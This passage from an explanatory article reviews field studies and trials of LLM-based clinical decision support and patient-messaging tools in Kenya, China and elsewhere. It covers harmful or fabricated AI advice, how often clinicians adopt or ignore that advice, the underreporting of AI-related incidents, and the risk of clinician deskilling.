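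In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians used the system. They compared the clinician's notes before the advice, the advice itself and the final record, a comparison that most message studies lack. The physicians found fabricated or inaccurate content in 3.4% of the outputs. In one, the AI misread "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

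They judged 115 outputs (7.8%) to contain potentially harmful advice, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared at least partly in the final record. The clinicians' own first notes raised a safety concern in 547 visits, and the advice led them to remove or reduce the risk in only 118 of these (22%). The researchers conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

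That conclusion is probably too strong. When the researchers re-examined the outputs with major safety concerns, many were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then kept the treatment would count as having adopted harmful advice, although the advice had changed nothing. One reviewer also raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. The finding about helpful advice is stronger. In 362 visits, clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan despite useful guidance from the AI, so they ignored good advice far more often than they took bad advice.

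Penda then changed the tool so that it checked each visit automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits and reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model the tool uses.

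*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

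Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

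Independent physicians rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. These ratings are weaker evidence of better care than they seem, because the software let clinicians copy the AI's suggestions into the record. A clinician could improve the written plan without treating the patient much differently.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the tool's most serious warnings. They considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully or not at all in only 427 cases, so they must have followed it partly in at least 289 of the cases judged unjustified. These would count as successes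 in a log that recorded whether clinicians responded to an alert.

### A chatbot before the appointment

A trial in two Chinese hospitals looked for AI influence in the doctors' notes. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), patients spent about three and a half minutes describing their symptoms to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The chatbot then wrote a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it.

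Tao and colleagues tested whether specialists were adopting the AI's conclusions by training a program to distinguish specialists' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from their notes on patients who had not. The program did no better than chance. The specialists also recorded similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in each group. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt what the AI wrote.

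The design made copying difficult, though. Specialists read the report on the patient's phone so that they could not paste it into the record, and they spent an average of 15 seconds on it. Depending on the topic, about 24% to 31% of the specialists' notes also had no relevant entry to compare with the report. This kind of test measures a general shift in how doctors write. If the chatbot suggested a wrong diagnosis to one patient in 50 and the specialist accepted it every time, the program would be very unlikely to detect it.

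Of the 111 specialists who took part, 72 found the chatbot useful for decision-making, and 63 of those 72 valued its diagnostic suggestions. The trial is good evidence that a brief AI report did not greatly change the doctors' notes, but it does not show how the doctors handled incorrect reports.

### Why many errors are never counted

Hospitals and regulators also learn about errors from incident reports. In the US, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and hospitals have a narrower duty to report. In the UK, staff and patients can report problems with devices to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. These duties and channels apply only to devices, and many tools that write clinical text are not devices. The Dutch hospital treated its drafting tool as outside the device rules. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was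 outside its remit, although the tool advised on diagnosis and treatment.

General systems for reporting patient-safety incidents accept reports about anything, including software. But to report harm from AI-generated text, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the text, know that AI wrote it and fill in a form. Suppose AI omissions harm 100 patients in a year. If staff notice 40 of the injuries, trace half of those to a note or message and report a quarter of the ones they trace, the system receives five reports. If only two of those mention AI, a search for AI incidents will find two of the 100 cases.

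The patient who took clarithromycin could easily be among the other 98. A hospital would admit her with muscle breakdown and record a drug interaction. Doctors knew about that interaction long before anyone used AI to answer messages, so nobody would have a reason to look at the reply.

A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety, including in Utah's prescription pilot, where the state said nobody had reported a serious incident. Report counts also don't include the total number of notes, so ten reports could come from 1,000 notes or from ten million.

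The search was more active in the Kenyan trial, where research assistants phoned patients three and 14 days after their visit and physicians reviewed every serious event. There were 27 hospital admissions and six deaths across both groups, and the physicians judged that the tool had caused none of them. Few clinics could follow up patients this way all the time. In their earlier review, Agweyu and colleagues doubt that developers and hospitals would monitor continuously unless a regulator required it.

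### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

If regular use of AI weakens the knowledge that clinicians need to notice a missing warning, their review will become less reliable, even if the AI stays the same.

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

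A fall that large would matter to patients whenever the system was unavailable. But the study compared different patients at different times, and the doctors may have chosen to use AI for only some kinds of patient. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also very different from remembering a drug interaction. There is a serious possibility that people who check AI-generated text lose skill too, but this study doesn't show that they do.

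There is an argument that AI-generated clinical text could weaken doctors' skills, but very little measurement of the effect. Preston and colleagues point out that doctors do some of their thinking while writing a note, because they have to decide what matters and how the findings fit together. Trainees learn to reason partly by doing this. A trainee who only ever edits an AI scribe's notes may never get enough practice at deciding what a note should contain, which is the skill needed to catch an omission. This gap would also be harder to detect than a loss of skill in an experienced doctor, because the trainee would have no earlier performance for comparison.

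AI could also improve skills. A clinical officer who sees the same red alert about a child's antibiotic dose ten times may start to get the dose right without it. In their trial report, Agweyu and colleagues raise both possibilities and call for research into which designs encourage critical reasoning. A hospital could measure the effect on its own staff by occasionally withholding the AI draft and having a colleague score the reply for missing content, though it would need to start scoring replies before the tool arrives.

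### Comparing the clinic with the laboratory

Clinicians leave out a great deal of good advice, both in the field records and in the experiments. Physicians in Wu and colleagues' study often omitted appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and Kenyan clinicians did much the same with real patients. Both kinds of evidence also suggest that counting how often clinicians follow bad advice can exaggerate the AI's influence. Physicians in the Madrid trial often reached the AI's wrong answer without having seen it, and in Nairobi some of the harmful advice repeated the clinician's own plan.

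Clinicians relied on drafts less in the US pilots than in Biro and colleagues' simulated inbox, where at least a third of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Staff in the pilots ignored most drafts and edited nearly all the rest. Low use gives patients some protection. In the earlier example of 10,000 drafts with ten faulty ones, staff who used a fifth of the drafts would use about two of the faulty ones. With the miss rate from Biro's study, one or two would reach patients, instead of six or seven. This assumes that staff use faulty drafts as often as sound ones, and that a doctor who starts with a blank reply thinks of the warning unaided. The estimate would also stop holding as drafts improve and staff use more of them. Most of these logs date from 2023 to 2025, when the tools ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

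None of the message or scribe studies gives a detection rate, because none established how many drafts were wrong before clinicians edited them. A hospital could measure the rate for a particular omission without reading thousands of randomly chosen replies. In an afternoon, a pharmacist could probably search a year of messages for patients who mentioned clarithromycin and had simvastatin on their medication list, then count how many drafts and how many replies told them to stop the statin.
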